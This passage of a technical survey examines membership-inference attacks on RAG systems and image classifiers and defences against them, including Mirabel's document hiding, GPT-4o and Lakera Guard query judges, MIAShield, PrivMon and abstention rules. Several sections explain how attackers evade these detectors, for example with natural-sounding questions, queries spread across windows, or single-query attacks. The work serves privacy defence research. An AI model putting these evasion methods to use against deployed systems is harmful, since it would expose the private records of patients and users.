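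The problem would be worse against IA, because the attacker can count refusals over 30 questions. On NFCorpus, the system would refuse about 27 of the 30 if the document was in the database and about 10 if it was not. Refusals about the same document probably come in clusters, but a difference this large would still be easy to see.

#### What remains after hiding

Hiding reduced IA's accuracy from 90.3% to 49.2% on NFCorpus, from 86.8% to 51.0% on SCIDOCS and from 75.5% to 58.3% on TREC-COVID. The NFCorpus result slightly overstates the protection. The accuracy, precision and recall that Choi and colleagues report for that result are consistent only if about 58% of the tested documents were members. In that case, the attack still identified 23% of members at a false-positive rate of about 15%, an advantage of 0.08.

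MBA lost less of its effectiveness. On SCIDOCS, its accuracy after hiding was only 60%, but 79% of the documents it classified as members were still correctly classified. It identified 28% of the members at a false-positive rate of about 7%. Choi and colleagues don't report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, so we can't rule out from their results that a small group of documents remains easy to identify.

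It is unclear why MBA still worked against Mirabel. Choi and colleagues attribute the remaining leaks to queries that Mirabel misses, but in their two detection tests Mirabel missed none of the MBA queries about members on SCIDOCS and at most 4% on TREC-COVID. It may have missed more in the attack test, which used a larger sample. The language model may also have found the missing words in a near-copy of the hidden document, since Mirabel removes only the closest match.

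Another weakness is that Mirabel decides separately for each query, so a document hidden from a very specific question is still available to a broader one that falls below the threshold. Choi and colleagues argue that such queries are too general or too loosely connected with the target for the attack to succeed. Their results for IA on TREC-COVID partly support this, since accuracy fell to 58% even though Mirabel missed a third of the queries. But they did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and looked for questions just below the threshold, or who compared the answers to broad and specific questions about the same document.

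#### Comparison with differential privacy

Choi and colleagues also tested a RAG system that adds differentially private noise as the language model writes its answer, with a total ε of 2. It protected better than Mirabel against MBA, but IA was still 78.8% accurate on SCIDOCS. That is an advantage of 0.58, below the maximum of 0.76 that ε = 2 allows. Their version also left document selection without privacy protection. Adding Mirabel reduced IA's accuracy to 50.4%.

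### The effect on answers

Choi and colleagues tested how hiding affects the answers honest users get. They used two sets of general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with a tenth of Wikipedia as the database, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text. When the system retrieved five passages, Mirabel reduced the share of correct answers from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA. With the differentially private system, the shares were only 3.0% and 25.5%.

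The paper describes the sample as 200 questions from each set. The 95% margin of error for a score near 73% is then about six percentage points either way, so the three-point drop on TriviaQA, or six questions, could be due to chance. The margin for Natural Questions is probably wider. A score of 27.2% would require 54.4 correct answers out of 200, but this and the other scores fit a sample of 99, which would give a margin of about nine points.

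Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 and 100 retrieved passages. Mirabel lowered the score in five of the six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, so a small loss is more likely than none. Both systems answered the same questions, so counting how many answers got better and how many got worse would give a more precise estimate of the loss, but only the totals are available.

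The choice of database matters more than the sample size. Choi and colleagues measured answer quality on Wikipedia and privacy on collections of research papers, and they did not measure answer quality where Mirabel flagged a quarter of benign queries. Even on Wikipedia, hiding made it harder to find the right passage. On TriviaQA, the share of questions whose answer appeared in the first five passages fell from 57.5% to 51.5%.

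They explain that the language model can usually find the answer in another passage. That is plausible for trivia, since many articles repeat the same facts. But other passages would not help a doctor who asks what a particular patient's last scan showed. If the system hides that patient's record, it may answer from another patient's without warning the doctor. A refusal would at least show the doctor that something was missing.

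### Judging a query by its wording

If a detector checks only the query, a refusal reveals nothing about the private documents, so the operator can openly refuse the queries it flags. How well this works depends on how many attacks the detector catches.

Naseh and colleagues tested two such detectors. One was GPT-4o, which they gave a few examples and asked to classify queries as natural or as probing for hidden context. The other was Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for attempts to manipulate language models.

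| Queries | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct membership questions (Anderson and colleagues) | 100% | 16% |
| S²MIA | 63% | 7% |
| MBA | 93% | 97% |
| Interrogation Attack | 1.2% | 5% |

GPT-4o caught most of the queries with recognisable templates and almost none of the natural questions. It also flagged only about 0.2% of benign queries. Lakera Guard was less consistent, understandably, since it is designed for a wider range of attacks. It flagged none of the benign questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but 12.6% of real patients' benign questions from a medical chatbot. It flagged a smaller share of the Interrogation Attack's queries.

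Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with their own GPT-4o judge. It flagged at least 96% of S²MIA and MBA queries on every collection, but between 0% and 1.6% of IA queries. Naseh and colleagues found 63% for S²MIA, which suggests that a judge's performance depends a good deal on its instructions and the test queries.

Refusing 93% of MBA queries would cut that attack's advantage to 7% of its original size, but refusing 1.2% of IA queries would make almost no difference. An attacker who knows the system has a judge can ask natural questions, so the judge mainly stops careless attackers.

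An operator could still combine judging the wording with measuring closeness, by openly refusing queries with an obvious template and using document hiding for natural questions that come too close to one record. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Naseh and colleagues tested this combination.

### A second test of both detectors

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested a language-model judge and Mirabel against their own five-question attack, MEntA. For the judge, they used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, with Naseh and colleagues' instructions. They kept Mirabel's ρ at 5% and used the same three collections as Choi and colleagues, but got very different results.

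| Documents | Judge: MEntA | Judge: benign | Mirabel: MEntA | Mirabel: MBA | Mirabel: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 6.1% | 3.3% | 73.8% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 26.3% | 15.1% | 99.1% | 59.3% | 88.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 5.8% | 7.6% | 45.4% | 46.6% | 51.8% |

The judge flagged about 6% of MEntA queries on two of the collections. On SCIDOCS it flagged 26%, but it also flagged 15% of benign queries. On TREC-COVID it flagged benign queries slightly more often than attack queries.

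Mirabel caught 99% of MEntA queries on SCIDOCS, but it also flagged 88% of benign ones, so a flag was little evidence of an attack. On all three collections, it flagged benign queries more often than MBA queries. Choi and colleagues had instead found that it caught at least 96% of MBA queries about members and flagged at most 26% of benign queries.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the false positives by saying that Choi and colleagues used Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions are less closely tied to particular documents. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues also measured false positives on NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID. At least three other differences between the tests could have contributed.

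The two studies used different benign queries. Choi and colleagues used 323 for NFCorpus, 500 for SCIDOCS and 50 for TREC-COVID, while Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 for each. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' queries may have been much more specific. Their published example for SCIDOCS asks whether Deep Voice supports a certain kind of neural network. The collection contains a paper about Deep Voice, so a benign query of this kind should closely match one document.

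The systems also used different embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Choi and colleagues used BGE-M3, and Nguyen and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 by default. Mirabel depends entirely on the similarities these models produce, so the same formula can flag very different shares of queries if one model places a query much closer to its best match than another does.

Finally, the two groups may have measured recall differently. Choi and colleagues counted only queries about documents in the database, while Nguyen and colleagues give a single figure for all attack queries. If some of those queries were about absent documents, which Mirabel is designed not to flag, the figure understates how often Mirabel catches queries about documents in the database. This could explain part of the low recall for MBA, but not the false positives.

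Nguyen and colleagues' false-positive rates are probably the better guide for a system whose users look up individual records, because those users ask specific questions. Choi and colleagues' rates may be closer for a system that answers broad questions from many documents. Neither group used queries from real users of a private database, so an operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

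The second test also doesn't show whether hiding documents is worthwhile, because Nguyen and colleagues measured how often Mirabel flagged their queries, but not how well MEntA worked once the system hid the flagged documents. On SCIDOCS, where Mirabel flagged nearly every query, hiding might stop the attack, but honest users would lose the best match for most of their questions. On TREC-COVID, more than half of the MEntA queries would still reach the target document if it was in the database.

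### Leaving out part of a classifier

An operator cannot remove one record's influence from a trained classifier when a query arrives, but can prepare for such queries before training. In *MIAShield*, Jarin and Eshete (2022) split the training data into four or five separate parts and trained a model on each. When someone submits an image, a component called an exclusion oracle checks whether it belongs to one of the parts. If it does, the system leaves out the model trained on that part and combines the predictions of the others, none of which was trained on the image. If the oracle finds no match, the system uses all the models.

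The version published in 2023 describes the same five kinds of oracle, which Jarin and Eshete designed to cope with images altered to different degrees. The accuracy figures below come from the 2022 version and apply to unaltered images.

| Oracle | How it chooses a model to leave out | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Leaves out the model most confident in the winning label | 36–40% |
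| Exact match | Compares a digital fingerprint that changes if any pixel changes | 99.99–100% |
| Approximate match | Compares a fingerprint that stays similar after small changes | 99.99–100% |
| Classifier | Uses a separate model trained to recognise members of each part | 98–99.7% |
| Chain | Tries exact matching, then approximate matching, then the classifier | 99–99.95% |

The confidence oracle did poorly because the most confident model is often not the one trained on the image. The chain was slightly less accurate than exact matching alone, probably because every non-member reaches the classifier, which sometimes produces a false match.

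Jarin and Eshete tested the defence with seven attacks on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the strongest label-only attack had an AUC of 0.77 against an ordinary model and 0.50 against MIAShield with approximate matching. The classifier's accuracy on new images fell only from 69.7% to 68.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the same attack's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.50, and accuracy rose slightly, from 39.5% to 41.1%. Differentially private training also brought attacks on CIFAR-10 close to guessing, but the classifier's accuracy was only 50%.

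As with Mirabel, replacing the exclusion with a refusal would undo the protection. An exact-match oracle that refused every training image and answered every other query would have an r1 of 1 and an r0 of 0, so a single query would reveal whether an image was a member.

Even if the system never refuses a query, the time it takes to search the private data can reveal whether a record is in it. In Jarin and Eshete's exact-match search, the system can stop when it finds a member, but it has to check the whole list before it can rule out a match. They shuffle the list before each search to make the time for members less predictable, but acknowledge that this may not remove the leak completely. A search that always takes the same time would be safer.

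Jarin and Eshete also tested attackers who altered images to get past the oracle. After shifts of up to five pixels on CIFAR-10, the oracle was right only 53% of the time. Half of the test images were non-members, so an oracle that never left out a model would have scored about 50%. Yet the attack's AUC remained 0.51, compared with 0.68 against an undefended model. They argue that large alterations weaken the attack itself, but the attack still worked on the undefended model. Much of the protection seems more likely to have come from splitting the data, so that only one model in five had seen each image, and from adding altered copies during training. Their tables have no results for the same group of models without an oracle, which would have separated these effects from the oracle's.

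MIAShield's results are now mainly of historical interest. Jarin and Eshete used AlexNet, an image classifier that was already ten years old, and their undefended CIFAR-10 model was 98.9% accurate on its training data but only 69.7% accurate on new images. With such heavy overfitting, almost any defence has a large leak to reduce. They also reported AUC and advantage rather than the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and did not test the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues had introduced. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (Fu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea of combining models to language models that use RAG or fine-tuning.

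## Rejecting queries that resemble earlier queries

A system can also look for membership tests without consulting its private data, by comparing each new query with earlier ones. Researchers call this stateful detection and first developed it against evasion attacks, in which someone keeps making small changes to an input until a classifier mislabels it. The first label-only membership attacks work in much the same way, and they also send many nearly identical queries.

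### Why the early attacks repeat themselves

A label-only attacker tries to measure how far a record lies from the decision boundary, because members tend to lie further away. One label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to find the boundary by trial and error. The boundary attack that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record, requesting labels as it goes. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 2,500 queries per record to match attacks that use confidence scores. Those queries would have cost about 25 cents at one commercial service's prices.

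Another attack sends only a few shifted or rotated copies of the record. It is usually less accurate than the boundary attack, but it gives a detector far fewer queries to compare.

### How PrivMon decides

Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PrivMon*, adapted stateful detection to privacy attacks on image classifiers. (They abbreviate membership inference as MFA and use MIA for model inversion, which reconstructs training inputs, so their MIA results do not concern membership.) PrivMon handles each query in four steps:

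1. Pass the image through AlexNet, an existing image classifier, and keep its internal activations as a list of numbers, called features.
2. Find the K most similar images among the last w queries.
3. Average the distances between their features and those of the new image.
4. Send the query to the protected model if the average exceeds a threshold T, and reject it otherwise.

Ko and colleagues set K to 2, w to 5,000 and T to 350 for all attacks and datasets. They chose T by trying values from 250 to 450 against several of the same attacks, so their results may be somewhat optimistic.

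PrivMon compares features because shifting an image by one pixel can change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows. Blacklight, an earlier detector for evasion attacks, compares pixels. When Ko and colleagues tested it on shifted and rotated copies, its AUC for telling attack queries from benign ones was between 0.50 and 0.56, little better than guessing.

Comparing every new image with every stored one would be slow, so PrivMon first gives each image a short code. It divides the space of possible features with 2,048 random planes and records which side of each plane the image falls on. Similar images usually get similar codes, so PrivMon calculates exact distances only for stored images whose codes match. On one server, it could process more than two million small images a day with less than 3 GB of memory.

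### What PrivMon stopped

HopSkipJump and QEBA in the table are boundary attacks, and the other two use altered copies.

| Attack | Images | Queries per record | Detection AUC | Attack accuracy, no defence | Attack accuracy, PrivMon | Benign queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 4,233 | 1.00 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-100 | 3,954 | 1.00 | 96% | 50% | 0% |
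| QEBA | CIFAR-10 | 5,040 | 1.00 | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| QEBA | CIFAR-100 | 4,715 | 1.00 | 97% | 51% | 0% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.88 | 79% | 54% | 1.9% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.88 | 92% | 74% | 4.5% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 0.95 | 81% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 11 | 0.95 | 94% | 57% | 3.8% |

PrivMon answered at most two queries from each boundary attack before it flagged one. It worked less well against shifted copies, which still gave the attacker 74% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

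The 50% results depend on how the test treated a refusal. Ko and colleagues assumed that an attacker has to stop once a query is refused. But the system normally answers the first query about a record, and that answer is enough for the simple attack that labels every misclassified record a non-member. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that this attack was 83.5% accurate on a CIFAR-100 model, compared with 88.0% for the boundary attack, so even a perfect detector of repeated queries would have reduced the attacker's accuracy on that model by less than five percentage points. Ko and colleagues' models were probably heavily overfitted too, since attacks on CIFAR-100 without the defence were more than 90% accurate.

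The low rejection rates for benign queries may not hold in every system. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that PrivMon rejects honest queries when several people send similar images within the same window, but they expect this to be rare. It would be routine in a hospital that submits neighbouring slices of the same scan. Video has the same problem, but Ko and colleagues want PrivMon to reject similar frames because they found that an attacker could use them in place of altered copies and infer membership with about 90% accuracy.

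PrivMon can also return a random label instead of an open refusal, but an honest user could mistake it for a real answer.

### How many queries to store

PrivMon discards queries once they leave the window, so an attacker can avoid a match by sending no more than one query about each record per window. If the window holds w queries, the attack needs M queries per record, and the system receives Q queries a day, the attack takes about (M − 1) × w/Q days. The table uses a Q of one million.

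| Queries per record | Window of 5,000 | Window of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,233 (HopSkipJump) | 21 days | 423 days |
| 11 (rotated copies) | 72 minutes | 1 day |
| 5 (shifted copies) | 29 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1 | no delay | no delay |

The window therefore delays boundary attacks considerably but barely delays short attacks. Queries about different images do not resemble one another, so an attacker can test many images at the same time. With a window of 100,000, testing 2,500 images with 11 rotated copies each would take about half a day at the processing speed Ko and colleagues assume. They estimate 1,196 days because they allow the attacker only one query per window in total.

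In their own experiment, an attacker could evade the defence by testing many images at once. With a window of 5,000, an attacker who spread shifted copies of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images over successive windows was 78% accurate, almost as accurate as with no defence. Enlarging the window to 100,000 cut accuracy to 52% but raised the share of benign queries rejected from 2.3% to 5.0%. For rotated copies on CIFAR-100, the larger window cut accuracy from 91% to 58% but raised the share of benign queries rejected from 4.0% to 9.8%.

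A larger window raises the benign rejection rate because each new image has more chances to match an unrelated one. If one in a million pairs of unrelated images is close enough to trigger a rejection, a new image has a 0.5% chance of matching something in a window of 5,000 images and a 9.5% chance in a window of 100,000.

### Whose queries to store

An operator also has to decide whether to compare a query only with earlier queries from the same account or with those from all accounts. Comparing within one account is better for privacy, because a rule that uses only the user's own history can be simulatable, meaning that the user could predict its refusals and so learns nothing new from them.

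Keeping a separate record of past queries for each account is easy to get around. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limits on queries would work, because one person can open many accounts. With five accounts, an attacker could send five shifted copies of an input without sending two from the same account. A boundary attack would need thousands of accounts to avoid all repetition, so separate records still make that attack harder.

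Blacklight closes this gap by keeping one record of all users' queries, but its refusals then reveal what other people have submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, submitting 1,000 as other users and then all 2,000 as the attacker. The system refused exactly the 1,000 images it had already received, so the attacker identified all of them without error. If the classifier screened scans for cancer, an insurer with a copy of someone's scan could find out whether a doctor had submitted it. Anyone could also block other users from submitting an image by sending it first.

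This is also a form of membership inference, but the private data are the users' queries rather than the training set. A defence with a shared memory can therefore protect people in the training data while exposing the queries of those who use the system.

PrivMon monitors a single stream of queries, so it probably has the same leak, but only for queries still in the window. At a million queries a day, a window of 5,000 queries covers about seven minutes, and one of 100,000 covers about two and a half hours. Making the window longer to stop attackers who spread out their queries also exposes honest users' queries for longer.

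#### A random threshold

As a possible remedy, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the system refuse a query only after it has received a random number, T, of similar ones. They did not test this.

Suppose that T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to m, and that the system keeps the same T for all copies of an image. The system then refuses the tester's first upload with probability 1/m if one other person has submitted the image, and always answers it if nobody has. The tester's advantage falls from 1 to 1/m, and sending more copies does not increase it. But if the system refuses the first upload, the tester is still certain that someone else has sent the image.

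A large m also gives membership attackers more answers. With m = 100, the tester's advantage is only 0.01, but an attack with 11 rotated copies would finish without a refusal 90% of the time. Boundary attacks would still be refused within about 100 queries. If the operator is mainly worried about long attacks, a random threshold therefore protects other users' queries fairly well, but it does little to stop short attacks.

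### Detection and false positives

Every detector of this kind needs a threshold for how close two queries must be before it rejects one. A larger distance threshold detects more attacks but also rejects more queries from honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived limits on this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

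In their simplest model, the detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags the image if the result exactly matches an earlier one. Each honest image lies close to its own whole-number point, and a false positive occurs when it rounds to a different point. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to every value. If e is the chance that the noise changes the rounded version of an image that started exactly on its point, then

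detection rate ≤ 1 − e × (1 − false-positive rate).

Hooda and colleagues' formula for e gives the chance that the noise changes every one of the d rounded values, which is practically zero for a real image. Their published limit is correct but would permit almost perfect detection. In this model, a single changed value is enough to avoid a match, so the exact chance is

e = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d,

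where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can flag at most about 82% of attack queries when β is 0.125, and only 8% when β is 0.15. Exact matching is unusually fragile, and a detector that tolerates small differences would lose accuracy more gradually.

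Hooda and colleagues also derived a limit on how well detectors that tolerate differences can detect attacks. The limit rises with the false-positive rate and with the typical distance between honest users' images, and it falls as the attacker's changes get larger. It is loose in practice because, when the false-positive rate is near zero, it rules out good detection only if the attacker's changes are at least as large as the average difference between two unrelated images.

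Their experiments measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA, another evasion detector, on up to a million images. Detecting more attack queries always meant flagging more queries from honest users, and this trade-off got worse as the attacker changed the images more. But large changes also gave the attacker poorer information about the model.

Ko and colleagues' results for membership inference fit this pattern. When attackers who knew PrivMon's design made their queries dissimilar, it detected none of them, but the boundary attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 71%, compared with 86% without a defence.

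### Newer detectors

Attackers who adapt to a particular detector have defeated several stateful defences. In a 2026 evaluation of such defences against evasion attacks, randomly cropping and resizing each input reduced the attacks' success rates by up to 26.5%.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also uses randomness, but adds a second check to reduce false positives. Its detector first picks out groups of similar queries, using secret random choices so that an attacker cannot predict which queries will match. It then looks at how the model's confidence scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses queries in response to the model's earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Frames from a security camera may look alike, but they lack this pattern because nobody chose them that way.

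In their tests, the detector found every attack sequence, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%. Other leading detectors found 97% of them, with a false-positive rate of 42%. The tests covered evasion attacks, but one of these was HopSkipJump, which membership attackers also use to find the boundary, so the approach may well work against membership inference too. However, if the system returns only labels, refusals based on the second check could leak information about the hidden confidence scores.

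### Attacks that need only one query

All of these detectors rely on the attacker sending similar queries. Two attacks from 2024 avoid doing so: YOQO, from *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), and *OSLO*. In both, attackers train their own models on similar data and use them to prepare one altered copy of the record, chosen so that the target model will probably keep the original label if the record was in its training data and change it if not. Attackers do most of this work on their own computers, where the operator cannot observe it.

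Wu and colleagues report that YOQO is about as accurate as the boundary attack, which used more than 20,000 queries per record in their comparison. They designed YOQO partly to avoid detection, but none of the five defences they tested keeps a history of queries. They measured only its average performance, because a single label gives the attacker no threshold to adjust.

The evidence for *OSLO* is stronger on this point. On CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 6.7% of members with one query each, while the best earlier label-only attack identified 0.3%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the figures were 18.9% and 2.7%. Sending more queries about the same record did not significantly improve the attack, so an attacker has little reason to send them.

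The first query about a record normally resembles nothing in the query history, so PrivMon would refuse a YOQO or OSLO query about as rarely as an honest one, whether or not the record was a member. Either attack would keep nearly all of its advantage. Better hashing or a longer window cannot fix this. A detector has to judge a single query by something other than the query history. Choi and colleagues compare it with the private documents, but this brings back the risk that refusals reveal membership.

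Checking query history may be more useful for RAG systems, where the strongest attacks still ask five or 30 questions about each document. Ko and colleagues tested PrivMon only on images and left text for later work. A text version would have to recognise when differently worded questions concern the same document. A doctor asking five questions about one patient could also look much like an attacker.

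## Rejecting queries on which the model is unsure

Many classifiers already reject queries on which their confidence is low. This rule can be applied without a history of earlier queries, but it usually makes membership inference easier. Models tend to be more confident about their training records, a difference that Shokri and colleagues exploited in the first attack of this type, so a confidence threshold rejects non-members more often than members.

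### What a low-confidence refusal reveals

Suppose a classifier refuses 5% of attack queries about members (r1 = 0.05) and 30% of those about non-members (r0 = 0.30). The refusals alone give an attacker an advantage of 0.25, the difference between the two rates.

A refusal is more informative here than an answer. If half of the targets are members, 86% of the refused records are non-members, but only 58% of the answered ones are members. So refusals mainly help an attacker identify non-members.

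If the system returns only labels, refusals also reveal information about its hidden confidence scores. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 99% of members and 85% of non-members. Without refusals, the attacker's advantage is 0.14. With the threshold, the responses might be as follows.

| Response | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 94.5% | 65% |
| Wrong label | 0.5% | 5% |
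| Refusal | 5% | 30% |

The best advantage is now 0.295, more than twice as high as before. The same threshold also benefits honest users, because it raises the accuracy of the answers they receive about new records from 85% to 93%.

An attacker can learn more by sending altered copies of a record. The model refuses inputs in a band around the decision boundary, and Li and Zhang found that members lie further from that boundary than non-members. An attacker should therefore have to alter a member more than a non-member before the model refuses it.

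*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier that returns every label whose confidence reaches a cut-off q that the attacker knows. When q is above 0.5, at most one label can reach it, so the classifier returns either one label or nothing, as it would with an ordinary rejection threshold.

In simulations with ten labels, the attacker's advantage was highest at a threshold of q = 0.6. It disappeared near 0, where the classifier returns every label, and near 1, where it returns none. The simulation settings imply that at q = 0.6 the classifier refuses about 45% of queries about members and 62% of those about non-members, which alone gives an advantage of about 0.17. Raising a low threshold can therefore increase the leak before reducing it.

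Zhu and colleagues also made the cut-off random, so the classifier sometimes left out a label just above q or included one just below it. More randomness reduced leakage but made the answer less useful. Overconfidence on training records increased leakage, so an operator can narrow the gap between r1 and r0 by training a better calibrated model. These results come from a statistical model of confidence scores rather than attacks on a trained network, although the scores of two real image classifiers fitted the model well.

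#### Refusing when several models disagree

Some systems measure doubt by training several networks on the same data and checking whether they agree. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, trained ten networks from different random starting points and found that more of them classified an image correctly if it was in the training set. Among images that the same number of networks got right, average confidence was almost the same for members and non-members, so most of the membership signal came from the level of agreement. They did not test refusals, but a rule that refuses when the networks disagree would give attackers this signal directly.

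Rezaei and colleagues proposed replacing the networks' average confidence with that of the most confident network among those that chose the ensemble's label. This left the ensemble's accuracy unchanged, and attacks that use the confidence scores often did little better than random guessing. Rejecting queries based on this score should leak less than rejecting them based on the average, but Rezaei and colleagues leave open how well the score reflects real uncertainty, which a system needs in order to reject the right queries.

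### Refusing when confidence is suspiciously high

Because the model tends to be more confident on members, an operator might reverse the rule and refuse the queries on which it is most confident. Suppose this refuses 40% of queries about members and 15% of those about non-members. An attacker who uses only the refusals again has an advantage of 0.25, but each refusal is now evidence of membership.

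The reversed rule also withholds the model's best answers, so honest users receive fewer answers and a larger share of them are wrong. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 queries right, including 198 of the 200 on which it is most confident, refusing those 200 lowers its accuracy on the queries it answers from 90% to about 88%.

If the system publishes scores, the reversed rule hides the extreme values that members are most likely to receive. But the operator can hide nearly as much and still answer users by capping the scores, for example by reporting anything above 99% as "99% or more". The attacker learns little more from the label and capped score than from a refusal, because the label is almost always correct at that level of confidence.

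Refusing queries at both low and high confidence could balance the two refusal rates. With the figures above, r1 would be 0.05 + 0.40 and r0 would be 0.30 + 0.15, so both would be 45%, which is a lot of refusals. The rates are also equal only on average, and an attacker can train similar models to find out how difficult a record is. A refusal probably means low confidence if the record is hard, which suggests a non-member, or high confidence if it is easy, which suggests a member.

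### Records that other models find hard

Difficulty also matters for the ordinary low-confidence rule, as a study of safety classifiers shows. These classifiers screen chatbot conversations for harmful content or signs that a user is in distress, and some developers train them on very sensitive conversations. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, built such classifiers from four language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using public datasets in place of private ones.

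The researchers trained a separate classifier on other data and selected the conversations whose correct labels it gave the lowest probability. "Low confidence" therefore means that a conversation is hard for a model that was not trained on it. They then attacked the target classifier by comparing its confidence with a reference model's.

On a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, the attack found 19% of the distressed users' conversations at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was 3.5 times as many as a leading attack found without the selection step, which implies that the leading attack found about 5.4%, barely more than the 5% that guessing would find. Across all four models, the AUC was highest for the tenth of examples with the lowest confidence and closest to chance for the tenth with the highest. On a classifier that screens social media posts for depression,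 concentrating on hard posts raised the AUC to 0.87, from between 0.61 and 0.65.

This is consistent with the finding that members receive higher confidence. An easy conversation gets high confidence whether or not the classifier trained on it. A hard one usually gets high confidence only if the classifier has memorised it, so membership affects confidence more for hard conversations.

Hughes and colleagues' result suggests that average rejection rates can hide large differences between records, although they did not test refusals.

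| Records | r1 | r0 | Advantage from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (25%) | 14% | 90% | 0.76 |
| Easy (75%) | 2% | 10% | 0.08 |
| All | 5% | 30% | 0.25 |

A model is 8.6 times as likely to answer a query on a hard record if the record is a member. An answer to a query that most models would refuse is therefore strong evidence of membership, so the attacker can infer who is a member as well as rule people out.

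The attackers in this study had an easier task than most chatbot users would. They saw the classifier's probabilities, whereas a user may see only that the chatbot has refused to continue. A false-positive rate of 5% is also lenient, because about one accusation in five would be wrong if half of the targets were members.

#### Filtering and noise

One of the two defences Hughes and colleagues considered was to filter vulnerable examples out of the training data according to their content. They compared these examples with others in three numerical representations of the text and found no statistically significant sign that the vulnerable ones were outliers. They concluded that such filtering would be ineffective, based on this comparison rather than on a classifier trained on filtered data.

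The other defence added random noise to the classifier's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. With a noise scale of up to 0.1, the attack's AUC fell by two to five percentage points and the classifier lost less than one point of accuracy. With a scale of 0.5, the attack's AUC against the smallest model fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

Like random refusals, noise that changes with every query is vulnerable to retries. The average of 50 responses with noise of scale 0.5 is about as precise as a single response with noise of scale 0.07, so averaging would undo most of the gain.

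Some developers repeat rare examples in the training data to give them more weight. Repeating them twice or four times raised the average AUC for hard examples by 0.11 and 0.14 respectively. Adding paraphrases instead lowered it by 0.08 and 0.10, and the classifier was still more accurate than one trained without extra copies.

### When a RAG system doesn't know

A RAG system that replies "I don't know" is also abstaining because it is unsure. It gives this reply more often when the target document is missing, so r0 is again higher than r1. Naseh and colleagues noticed this in early trials. They argued that the reply is stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer, since it suggests that the system found no relevant document. Their attack therefore lowers a document's membership score for every such reply, as does the newer attack by Nguyen and colleagues.

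Forcing the system to answer would remove only part of the leak. Suppose an attacker asks yes-or-no questions about a document.

| Response | Document present | Document absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 85% | 40% |
| Wrong answer | 10% | 30% |
| "I don't know" | 5% | 30% |

The attacker's advantage per question is 0.45. If the system had to guess instead of saying it didn't know, and half of the guesses were right, the advantage would fall to 0.325, but honest users who asked about a missing document would get a wrong answer 45% of the time instead of 30%. For a doctor asking about a patient's allergies, the reduction in the attacker's advantage would not justify the extra wrong answers.

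The leak is smaller when other documents contain the same facts, because the system can answer without the target. Naseh and colleagues therefore expect manuals and other shared reference material to be harder to attack. A patient's record is more exposed because it is often the only source of the facts it contains. Hiding the closest document, as Mirabel does, makes "I don't know" more likely for members too, which brings r1 closer to r0.

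### Abstaining after private training

Differential privacy limits how far apart the two rejection rates can be. For example, if ε is 1, δ is negligible and r1 is 5%, then r0 cannot exceed about 14%. Rates of 5% and 30%, as in the earlier example, require an ε of at least 1.79.

This limit applies to refusals as long as the rejection rule uses the private data only through the privately trained model. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) sorts common abstention methods by whether they meet this condition.

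| Method | Basis for refusing | Extra privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | The final model's confidence | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off | None |
| Deep Gamblers | An option to abstain, learned during the same training run | None |
| Self-adaptive training | The same, using a running average of the model's predictions during training | None |
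| Training dynamics (SCTD) | Disagreement between the final model and versions saved during training | None |
| Deep ensembles | The combined confidence of several separately trained models | Yes |
| SelectiveNet | Models trained separately for different levels of coverage | Yes |

The first five need only one private training run. The other two train on the private data several times, and each run uses up part of the privacy budget. To keep the whole system at (ε, δ), each of M models can have only about

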